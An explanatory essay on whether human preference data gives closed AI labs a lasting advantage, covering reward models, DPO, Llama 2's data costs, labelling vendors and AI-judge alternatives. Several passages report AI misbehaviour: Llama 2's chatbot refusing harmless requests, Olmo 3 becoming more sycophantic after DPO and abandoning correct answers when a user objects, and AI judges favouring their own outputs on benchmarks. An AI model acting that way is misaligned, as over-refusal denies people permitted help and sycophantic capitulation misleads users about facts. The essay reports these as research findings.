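# Is human preference data a lasting moat for closed AI labs?

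## What preference data is and what would make it a moat

Human preference data records which of two or more answers from an AI model people judge to be better. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use it in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into a usable assistant. They buy much of it from specialist vendors and rarely publish it. Many people in the industry regard it as a moat, an advantage that competitors cannot cheaply buy, copy or replace. It would mainly benefit closed labs, which release neither their training data nor their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

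Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses one prompt to show how much post-training changes a model's responses. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then a long run of loosely related web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been post-trained, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Some of what post-training teaches has a right answer that a computer can check, such as the result of a sum. Developers use comparisons for the rest, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

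### From a comparison to a trained model

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of language models, describes how the company collected preference data. An annotator wrote a prompt, two variants of the chatbot each produced an answer, and the annotator picked the better one by criteria that Meta supplied. The annotator also marked how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Each comparison consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The chosen answer is only better relative to the other, and Lambert's book chapter *Preference Data* points out that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

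People cannot judge every answer that a chatbot produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which returns a single score, r, for a prompt and an answer. The gap between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

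The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the gap is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person would choose A is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the gap. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Lambert's *Lecture 8* traces the formula to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952.

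Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that its predictions match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty of −ln(P), where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the annotator chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and the correction to the gap between the two scores is nearly three times as strong in the second case. Meta also used the strength ratings, adding a term that pushed the scores further apart for pairs with a clear winner. Even so, on new comparisons about helpfulness, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" pairs, where a coin toss would get 50%, compared with 80.7% of the "significantly better" ones.

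In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on generating preference data efficiently, describes DPO as combining RLHF's two steps into one.

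Developers pay people to choose between answers as well as write them, because judging is easier than writing. Meta's researchers compared this to art, where most people cannot paint well but can still appreciate and criticise a painting. They argued that a model that imitates human-written answers can do no better than the best annotators and also picks up the careless work of the worst. Training on comparisons can take a model further, since annotators can recognise a good answer that none of them could have written. Lambert adds that judging is easier than writing for AI models too. This counts against the moat claim, because it means models can also produce preference labels.

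### Why labels age

Preference data is on-policy when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts.) Strictly, "on-policy" refers only to data from the latest version of the model, but Lambert notes that for preference data the current family of models is close enough. Off-policy data comes from elsewhere, such as a public collection of answers by a dozen older chatbots.

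Preference labels become less useful as the model changes, even when the annotators were right. Suppose an early chatbot often ignores half of the question. Annotators prefer the complete answers, the reward model learns this preference, and after a round of training nearly every answer is complete. The old comparisons are still correct, but they no longer help to distinguish between the chatbot's new answers, which may differ in one factual detail or in tone. The reward model also has to score kinds of text that were absent from its training. Meta's researchers warned in *Llama 2* that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" in this situation. They collected comparisons weekly and gathered new ones on the latest chatbot before each new round of tuning.

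The practical harm from stale data is less certain. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes off-policy data as easier to collect and more diverse. Meta added public datasets to its own and saw no harm from them. Lambert cites research that found on-policy data particularly important for RLHF, but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

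A lab's preference comparisons fit its own model better than a rival's, which protects the lab if a rival obtains them. But the comparisons also lose value with each new model the lab builds, so a lasting advantage would have to come from the ability to keep collecting new ones.

### Other human data that labs collect

Labs pay people for several kinds of work, and figures for "human data" often cover all of them. Preference data is human if a person chose the preferred answer, even when a model wrote both answers, as Meta's chatbot did. If another model or an automatic rule makes the choice, the data is synthetic, even though the record looks the same.

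Labs also buy good answers written by people, which the model learns to imitate. Meta counted 27,540 of these separately from its comparisons, and shifted effort towards comparisons when it noticed that the model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones. Human-written answers are not tied to the output of a particular chatbot, so they do not go out of date in the way comparisons do.

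People also write prompts, which determine the topics that training covers. Llama 2's annotators wrote a prompt and judged the answers in one sitting, but a lab can commission prompts alone. Specialists also write difficult tasks, such as a programming problem with a test that checks the solution automatically. The training signal from such a check is called a verifiable reward. It doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a lab's growing spending on experts is weak evidence about the value of comparisons.

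A user's thumbs-up is closer to preference data because it is a human judgement, but the user sees only one answer and has no guidelines to follow. Some products show users two answers and ask which they prefer. According to Lambert, some companies train on these comparisons, while others only use them to evaluate their models. The source of the data matters to whether it is a moat, because a competitor can hire a lab's vendor but not its users.

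### What Lambert's book claims

In the book's chapter on synthetic data, Lambert says he thinks it has largely replaced human data for the answers that models learn to imitate. He calls the picture more mixed for preference data, because academic work finds that synthetic labels perform comparably, "yet frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive moat". He adds that companies in the field think human data gives them an important technical edge, and that it is "often seen as a substantial moat".

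Both sentences are in the text dated 11 September 2026, and the web version of the chapter, Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, has the same wording. Lambert revises the book often, and the April 2025 version made the contrast more cautiously. Lambert wrote then that leading models still used human preference data, although academic work showed synthetic versions doing just as well, and that the literature was still working out what human preferences contributed. The print edition, Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came out in July 2026.

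Lambert's phrases "treat as" and "seen as" describe what labs believe, and he does not present them as measurements of an advantage. He writes that no study has focused on the right balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks, and that no one has studied whether human data gives finer control over a real product. His account still deserves some weight because he has commissioned human data himself at the AI company Hugging Face.

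The labs' secrecy and continued buying don't show that preference data is a moat. A lab may keep its comparisons private because its contracts require it, since Lambert reports that vendors' default terms often prohibit open release. It may keep buying only because it fears falling behind, and data that every serious competitor buys can be necessary without giving any of them a lasting advantage.

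### Four premises

Human preference data is a lasting moat for closed AI labs only if it adds something that other signals do not, rivals cannot obtain it, nothing cheaper can replace it, and these three conditions remain true as methods change. If any of the four conditions fails, the labs may still have a temporary or partial advantage, but not a lasting moat. Someone who gave each condition an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole claim only a 41% chance.

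Leaving price aside, human preference data adds something only if human comparisons teach a model things that it does not pick up from human-written answers, automatic checks or AI judges. This is plausible under Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased, so an AI judge's bias can pass systematically into the model. To test the premise, researchers could train copies of one strong model on the same prompts and answers, with human labels for one copy and only the other signals for the rest. If people in blind tests liked the copies equally well, that would refute the premise. People would need to do the final judging because an AI judge might favour the copy that had learned from AI labels.

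Whether rivals can get preference data depends partly on money. The moat argument fails if a competitor can buy equivalent labels from the same vendors, or train an equally good reward model on public data. It also fails if the competitor can skip the labels and train on the finished chatbot's answers, which is known as distillation. If cost is the only obstacle, the data favours rich developers, whether they are closed or open. A developer can also release its model weights and keep its preference data private, as Meta did with Llama 2. Meta let people download the weights under a licence, and added code examples and a guide to responsible use, but did not release its more than 1.4 million comparisons. It therefore held the asset that the moat claim concerns without being a closed lab. Anyone who downloaded the chat model still got the behaviour those comparisons had produced, without access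 to the comparisons themselves.

The low price of AI labels does not by itself refute the premise that nothing cheaper can replace human labels. As of 2026, Lambert puts a human comparison at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI label at less than one cent. A budget of $10,000 buys at most about 10,000 human labels or more than a million AI labels, but a million labels with the same bias could still be less useful. The premise would be refuted if, at every budget a lab would consider, a model trained on AI labels did at least as well as one trained with the same amount spent on human labels, on hard tasks as well as easy ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison and finds AI labels far ahead at low budgets, with human labels catching up at higher budgets on helpfulness but not on summarization. It does not settle whether larger models would behave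 the same way.

Lasting is the hardest of the four to satisfy, because a real advantage today can be gone two models later. It would count against a lasting advantage if a leading lab cut back on human comparisons without making its chatbot worse, or if a newcomer caught up after one round of buying. Two trends suggest the advantage may fade. By April 2025, Lambert already saw reinforcement learning for reasoning as the main area of innovation in post-training, and automatic checks can supply much of the signal there. He also observes that human labour costs roughly the same from year to year, while AI judges get better and cheaper. But skill in collecting comparisons may stay useful for longer than the comparisons themselves. A lab needs detailed instructions for annotators, a training pipeline that can absorb weekly deliveries, and people who can tell when a batch is bad. Lambert thinks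 few organisations have the capacity and expertise to make full use of such data. If this know-how is the real barrier, it is the lasting asset, and a rival would gain little from a leaked dataset.

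## What Llama 2's data cost and who can buy such data

A rival that wants preference data can use public datasets or pay for its own. Meta's purchase for Llama 2 in 2023 is the best-documented case of paying, and it shows how much the two options differed at the time.

### What Meta bought

*Llama 2* reports 1,418,091 comparisons, taken from conversations that averaged 3.9 turns (a turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply). Meta collected them in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and the annotators got faster with practice. Meta also trained its reward models on seven public datasets. Tokens, in the last column, are the word fragments that a language model reads.

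| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 798.5 |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 440.2 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 1.0 | 371.1 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 251.5 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 1.0 | 338.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 152.5 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 123.3 |
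| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 237.2 |

The public datasets and Meta's each held about 1.5 million comparisons. But more than a million of the public ones came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and only Anthropic's two datasets, with 166,353 comparisons between them, had conversations longer than one turn. Meta therefore had about 8.5 times as much of the kind of data most useful for training a chatbot.

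Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. On the helpfulness test, its own model matched the annotators' choices 63.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and 53.8% for a public reward model from the Open Assistant project.

The test favoured Meta in several ways. The annotators had followed Meta's guidelines and judged answers from Meta's chatbot, and Meta's reward model had trained on many comparisons of this kind. GPT-4 was only given a one-line request to choose the better of two answers, with no explanation of what Meta considered better. Open Assistant's reward model was also far smaller than Llama 2, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain its low score. Open Assistant trailed Meta by 9.4 points on this test but by 4.3 on Anthropic's public helpfulness data, even though Meta had trained on Anthropic's data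 as well.

Meta wanted this home advantage because it needed a model to judge its own chatbot. Still, a lead of 4.6 points over a general-purpose model with no special training is modest evidence for a moat. Meta argued that any gain in reward model accuracy directly improves the chatbot, and if so, a few points could be worth the money.

More data would probably have widened the lead. Meta trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of its data, and accuracy was still rising when it had used all the data. Larger reward models also did better on the same amount of data, so a rival could make up for some missing comparisons with a bigger model. The later comparisons were harder to learn from because, as the chatbot improved, annotators marked many more pairs as "negligibly better" or unsure. The batches were largest during this period.

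### A price extrapolated from one contract

Meta did not publish what it paid for the data. The figures in circulation come from Lambert, who was then helping to lead RLHF work at Hugging Face. On release day, he estimated in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, that the data cost about $25 million at market rates, though another passage put it at $20 million. He said the same day, on the *Llama 2* episode of the *Latent Space* podcast, that he had taken the price of Hugging Face's pilot contract for a small amount of similar data and scaled it up by "whatever, like 10 or a hundred x". He also said "order of 10 million" was a safe guess, partly because he had heard rumours of a similar sum for ChatGPT.

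Lambert soon lowered the estimate, but his corrections are inconsistent. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, he wrote that he had confused prompts with turns, of which there were four per prompt, and that he now expected Meta to have paid about $8 million, although dividing $20 million by four would give $5 million. The note he added to the original post puts the error at a factor of two, which would give $10 million or a little more. A later Interconnects post, *Alignment-as-a-service*, gives $6–10 million and attributes that range to the podcast, but the podcast's figures were higher. These are all one person's extrapolations, so their clustering around $10 million is not independent confirmation.

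At $8 million, each comparison cost about $5.60. If annotators made one comparison per turn, a whole conversation cost about $22. Mistaking that $22 for the price of a single comparison would raise the estimated total to $31 million. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), Lambert puts human preference data at $5–20 per comparison, or $7–28 million for Meta's volume. The true total is probably in that range, most likely in its lower half.

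Lambert has also estimated Meta's entire post-training budgets, which people can easily mistake for the price of the comparisons. He puts the Llama 2 budget at $10–20 million, including safety work and human-written answers, and the budget for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, at more than $50 million. He thinks Meta used a similar amount of preference data for both models, but Llama 3.1 was larger and had a post-training team of about 200 people. If the comparisons cost $8 million again, they were at most 16% of the Llama 3.1 budget. Lambert's estimates are not entirely consistent here either, since Interconnects (2024) says Meta probably spent "$10-20 million plus" on preference data alone, citing the Llama 2 numbers and rumours.

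### Buying comparisons

Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000 and delivered over six weeks. At $5.60 per comparison, that would buy about 89,000 comparisons, or 6% of Meta's total. The buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, while it and the vendor are still agreeing on what good work looks like. The aim is for the data to be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A first-time buyer may never reach that point. Deliveries continue even if its training and testing systems aren't ready, in which case it ends up paying for comparisons between answers from models it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks labs have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

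New buyers may also have to wait. Vendors have a limited number of good annotators, and they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Customers must book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. But Lambert is describing a period of very high demand, and he expects buying to become more automated and efficient.

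Because the standard terms often forbid publishing the data, other buyers rarely benefit from what one buyer pays for. Lambert also writes that, as a buyer, he would insist that the vendor not sell his prompts to anyone else. Terms like these give a lab exclusive use of its comparisons, but they don't stop a rival from hiring the same annotators to make new ones.

Meta's experience shows that buyers still have a lot of work to do. It gave candidate annotators four tests, one of which required them to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions about answer quality. When it bought human-written answers, it found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the resulting model. Lambert suspected that a shortage of annotators who could program was one reason for Llama 2's weakness at code. On the same *Latent Space* episode, Russell Kaplan of the vendor Scale AI said the company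 had about 350,000 people working on such tasks worldwide, and that much of its growth was in specialists such as programmers and accountants.

Over a million comparisons were not enough to make a chatbot that people wanted to use. The finished chatbot refused harmless requests, including one for a spicy mayo recipe, and Interconnects reports that people commonly blamed too much RLHF. Lambert later described the chatbot's uptake as "extremely low".

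### Scale AI, Surge and their customers

Meta did not name its vendors. Lambert said on the podcast that Surge AI and Scale AI, probably the two largest labelling firms, were both claiming some part in Llama 2, and that the truth was "really unclear". He recalled Surge announcing that it had supplied data. The evidence for Scale is weaker. One of the hosts had looked into its announcement and found a heavy hint but no direct claim. In it, Scale called itself a launch partner and promoted a platform for customising models, which it could have offered without labelling anything for Meta. A year later, Scale said explicitly that it had "provided a large amount of data" for Llama 3.1, including data for RLHF. Both firms may well have worked on Llama 2, since Meta's paper refers to annotation platforms in the plural.

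Scale had been known for labelling data for self-driving cars and the military. According to a Forbes report quoted in Interconnects, demand for RLHF raised its annualised revenue from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023. Surge overtook Scale without taking any outside investment, according to *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*. The encyclopedia article *Surge AI* gives its 2024 revenue as $1.2 billion and lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among its customers. If all five can use Surge, access to it gives none of them an edge over the others.

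In June 2025 Meta came close to taking a large vendor off the market when it bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A report by Reed for the site Moneyoval puts the price at $14.3 billion, which fits the $29 billion valuation others have given. OpenAI and Google then pulled back from Scale, according to Sacra's investment research piece *Meta Deal Opens Opportunity for Surge*. Antoine Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that rival labs were worried about leaks. Vendors see a lab's prompts, its models' answers and its evaluation methods, so a vendor half-owned by a competitor is a serious risk. Surge AI responded within days with a statement, *Data that Speaks for Itself, Independence that Speaks Volumes*.

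The labs' reaction is good evidence that they consider this information valuable. But after the deal, Meta's rivals could still buy human data from other vendors. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* says that several of these vendors gained from the disruption. It also cites an April 2026 update from Handshake, another vendor, that describes labelling as a commodity with low switching costs. Meta may not have gained much privileged access either. Reed reports that Meta's own researchers doubted the quality of Scale's data and came to rely more on Surge and a third company, Mercor.

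By 2026 vendors were selling much more than comparisons. Contrary Research describes a shift towards post-training services, including reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where AI agents practise tasks). The Information reports that newer companies hire experts in fields such as medicine and law, and build copies of apps like Salesforce and Excel for models to train in. Their contracts range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, and some labs, such as Anthropic, have tried many suppliers. The Information adds that these startups "seem to lack any sort of long-term defensible moat", which helps anyone who wants to buy from them.

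### How large is the labelling bill?

Human data may have become the main cost of building a leading model. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing power in 2024. They compared the combined revenue of major labelling vendors, such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the combined computing cost of training six models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

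The two totals cover different things. The vendors' revenue includes work for every other customer, work for experiments that never led to a released model, and Scale's military contracts. The computing total counts only the final training run of each of the six models and, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. A like-for-like comparison would give a much lower ratio, possibly below one. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for Scale in 2024, while Sacra gives $1.5 billion.

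Their estimate of growth is even harder to believe. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor's rapid growth from a tiny base. Scale and Surge together earned about $2 billion in 2024 on the lower figures. Dividing that by 88 gives about $24 million for 2023, but Scale alone ended that year with annualized revenue of $750 million.

Zhu and Kang also compare data and computing costs for individual models. Training MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples took about $500,000 of computing. They assume that a human-made sample would cost $100, which brings the data to $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. At Lambert's price for a Llama 2 comparison, the same number of records would cost about $800,000. The $100 is a guess at the price of an expert-made problem with an answer that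 a computer can check, so the example is weak evidence of what labs spend on preference data.

### Money and skill

Meta's progress in 2023 is better evidence on whether a latecomer can catch up by buying data. Its first LLaMA model, released early that year, had no RLHF, and Lambert puts its post-training cost at well under $1 million. By July, after 14 batches of comparisons, he thought Meta's new chat models were about level with ChatGPT except at coding. Meta also had a strong underlying model and plenty of computing power, so the comparisons don't explain all of its progress, but a lack of preference data did not hold it back for long.

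Preference labels also lose value as models change, so a lab that has bought them for years has a smaller lead than the size of its archive suggests. Interconnects reports that Hugging Face tried to take comparisons it had bought under a small contract and reuse them on a different model, and failed. One small failure is weak evidence, but it is consistent with labels losing value in this way.

The cost shuts out some developers. A university group would struggle to find $500,000 for a first contract that might yield little more than experience in running a second. For a company that can afford to train a leading model, $8 million for comparisons is not a serious obstacle. Lambert estimates that the whole Llama 2 project cost $20–45 million, so the comparisons were a minority of the spending.

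Skill takes longer to acquire than data. In 2023 Interconnects estimated that one to three people could train a good model on written instructions, but that RLHF like Meta's needed at least six to ten. An established lab already has such a team, while a newcomer can try to hire one but can't buy it from a vendor.

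## Can AI judges replace human annotators?

In 2023 Meta had little choice but to pay people to compare its models' answers. Lambert thinks that models of that time, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were too unreliable to supervise training data, and that AI judges became useful only with GPT-4. Anthropic had already used AI labels for a narrower purpose in Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model reads a written principle and picks the answer that fits it better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues note in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that even this method trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. Open developers soon tried using no human labels at all.

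### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, the first prominent preference dataset with AI labels. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers together, along with a written description of what each score meant, and had to explain its ratings. The ratings yielded 340,025 pairs, about a quarter of Meta's total for Llama 2.

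A reward model trained only on these pairs agreed with people on 66.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, against 72.0% for Meta's much larger model. Adding public human-labelled datasets raised the figure to 71.0%, but the gain may partly reflect overlap, since the added data came from the same collections as three of the four tests. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT data, which neither version of the UltraFeedback reward model had trained on, the human labels made almost no difference (65.2% with them, 65.1% without).

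In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, including Lambert, used the dataset to train a chatbot. For each prompt, they labeled the answer with the highest average rating as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, taught it to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, and then ran DPO on the pairs. A training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

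Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Llama 2's 70B chat model, which is ten times the size and was trained on Meta's human comparisons, scored 6.86. Much of Zephyr's score is due to its base model, since Mistral's own chat version of that model had already scored 6.84. Llama 2 also scored slightly higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, another chat test. GPT-4 graded both tests and had also supplied Zephyr's training labels.

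### Tülu 3's pipeline

By 2024 Lambert was at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), developed there, extended the UltraFeedback method into a full post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The team released the data and code.

The Tülu team reused prompts from the earlier imitation stage, added unused prompts from the same sources, and created others with precise constraints, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs. Four models from a pool answered each prompt. For some prompts, one answer came from the Tülu model in training, which made those comparisons on-policy. GPT-4o rated the answers on UltraFeedback's four qualities. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. The team then ran DPO on 271,409 pairs for the 8B model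 and 334,302 for the 70B model.

The table gives average benchmark scores. The last column is for Meta's own chat model, built on the same base. The 405B averages use a slightly different set of benchmarks.

| Size | Before DPO | After DPO | Finished Tülu 3 | Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

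Meta had bought human preference data for Llama 3.1, so the last two columns are the closest full-scale comparison of the two approaches. Tülu 3 scored higher at every size, but on tests that its developers had used to tune the recipe. At 8B and 70B, its lead comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval and the safety tests. On the other ten benchmarks, the two models are within about half a point of each other. The labels were also not the only difference, because Tülu 3 learned from answers written by GPT-4o and Claude and finished with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Even so, these scores show no clear benefit from Meta's human comparisons.

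The team also varied one factor at a time and found that including answers from the model in training worked better than using only other models' answers. Pairs containing those answers made up just 7% of the final 8B mix, though. The result matters for the moat claim because a developer with an AI judge can label new answers whenever its model changes, without waiting for a vendor's next batch of labels.

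Adding distinct prompts improved results, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining answers to the same prompts brought no improvement on average. Prompts not used in the imitation stage worked slightly better than those already used there, and a mixture worked best. So a developer with cheap labels still needs good prompts. In his lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert suggests that the labs' advantage may come more from their prompts and from users' implicit feedback.

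### Preference pairs without a judge

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues removed the judge as well. They gave Tülu 3's prompts to two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. Training the 8B Tülu model on these pairs raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, which used GPT-4o ratings and answers from much larger models, raised it to 63.0.

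The Tülu model ended up well ahead of its teacher, the 3B model, which scored only 57.5. A toy experiment shows how a model can outperform its teacher. A model that used 5.9 bold headings per answer dropped to 4.4 after learning to imitate answers with three. When DPO trained it to prefer three headings to two, it used 81.1. Imitation moves a model towards the example answers, but DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, which can take the model well past both.

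Labels from GPT-4o on the same pairs did no better than the size rule, with an average of 62.9. The two methods agreed on 80.5% of pairs. But preferring a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made the Tülu model worse, possibly because DPO was then teaching it to avoid answers better than its own.

Ai2 adopted the idea for its next family of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the imitation, DPO and verifiable-reward stages each improved its reasoning models, and that reinforcement learning produced larger gains when DPO came first. The DPO data for the 7B chat model contained no human labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's response was preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, another 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations.

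Some recipes from 2026 rely less on preference pairs of any kind. Lambert says on-policy distillation has become a core method. In this method, the model in training writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash learned from several specialist teachers this way. Other developers have a model write a checklist for each prompt and reward answers that satisfy it, which extends reinforcement learning to questions without a single right answer. But NVIDIA still combines human comparisons with AI feedback in its Nemotron models.

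### What the labels cost

Labelling as many comparisons as Meta used for Llama 2 would cost less than about $14,000 with AI, at Lambert's price of under one cent per label. Human labels would cost at least $1.4 million at his lowest price of $1 each, and more than $14 million at $10 each.

One cent per pair is optimistic for a careful pipeline. Geng and colleagues put the cost of Tülu 3's GPT-4o labelling at about $10,000, or 3.7 cents per pair in the 8B mix. It probably cost this much because GPT-4o made 16 ratings to produce each pair, scoring four answers on four qualities. At 3.7 cents, labelling as many pairs as Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost about $52,000, less than 1% of the $8 million Meta probably paid, while labels under the size rule are free.

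These prices exclude the cost of the computing needed to generate answers, and Meta's annotators wrote prompts as well as judging answers. But a university group that could never afford a vendor contract can afford AI labels, though how good those labels are is still an open question.

### Human and AI labels compared directly

In the cleanest test, Lee and colleagues took public datasets in which people had compared pairs of Reddit post summaries, or pairs of replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels that Google's PaLM 2 gave to the same pairs. PaLM 2 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a language model against each reward model, and people judged the outputs.

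| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies: preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: share rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

People liked summaries and helpful replies equally whether the model was trained on AI or human preferences. PaLM 2, the AI judge, had never been through reinforcement learning, which weakens the suspicion that AI judges only repeat preferences they learned from earlier RLHF. The largest PaLM 2 matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, about as often as people agree with each other, while the smallest matched it on 62.7%.

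The trained chatbots were small and the tasks easy by later standards. The human labels were older and off-policy, and Lee and colleagues had none of the control over guidelines and annotators that a lab pays for. The result shows that AI labels can replace ordinary public human labels on familiar tasks. It is weaker evidence about expert judgement of difficult answers, and the paper advises relying on trained human experts in medicine and law.

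Later work found more use for human labels. Lambert cites two 2025 papers, *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda and colleagues and *RLTHF* by Xu and colleagues, in which the best results on a wider range of tasks came from sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to an AI judge. Lee and colleagues had earlier combined the two sources and seen no gain over human labels alone, so it probably matters which comparisons people label. Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as the operation grows. This fits the finding in *Human or Synthetic?* that human labels caught up on helpfulness at higher budgets.

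If people are still needed only for hard cases, a lab might buy far fewer human labels than Meta did and pay more for each. Human data would still have a role, but a rival could more easily afford the smaller order.

### Noise, bias and what benchmarks miss

Lambert's distinction between noisy human labels and biased AI labels matters because collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answer A to long answer B. A sample of 100 users would typically miss that share by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. An AI judge that always adds 10 points to the longer answer's share would put A at 50%, however many times it was run. In training, each pair usually gets a single label, but the reward model averages over many similar pairs, so random errors partly cancel while a consistent preference for length remains.

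*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats an AI label as a stand-in for the probability that a human would prefer one answer over another, so "bias" means any systematic departure from human preferences. By that definition, labels from a representative sample of users are unbiased. People can still be wrong about facts, though, and Lambert and colleagues note in *Tülu 3* that both people and models tend to favour longer answers. Hired annotators' preferences may also differ from those of a product's users.

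DPO had an unintended effect on Olmo 3 that no single training example would reveal. Blank and colleagues asked the 7B model factual questions it could answer correctly, then had a simulated user object, for instance by telling it to acknowledge its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training examples contained a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't wrongly give in in any of them.

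The behaviour came from pairing answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B and preferring the larger model's. Qwen3-32B gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and training passed on that tendency along with its strengths. Training only on those pairs gave a rate of 35%, while reversing the labels cut it to 0.6%. Removing as many as 60,000 suspect examples barely changed the rate. The half of the data that GPT-4.1 had judged caused a much smaller increase, and the rate fell slightly after DPO in Tülu 3, which used a varied pool of models.

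Human labels might not have prevented this. People shown the same pairs would probably also have preferred the 32B model's answers, which were mostly better. Using a wider mix of answers is cheap and looks more promising.

Benchmarks scored by an AI judge are bad at catching bias in AI labels, especially when related models do both jobs. If GPT-4 rates a certain style highly, a chatbot trained on its labels adopts that style, and GPT-4 then rewards it. Lambert cites research showing that models favour their own answers. In Tülu 3, AlpacaEval alone accounts for 43% of the average gain from DPO for the 8B model and 54% for the 70B model. Scores on the other 11 tests still rose by about two points on average, so the gains don't come only from matching the judge's preferences.

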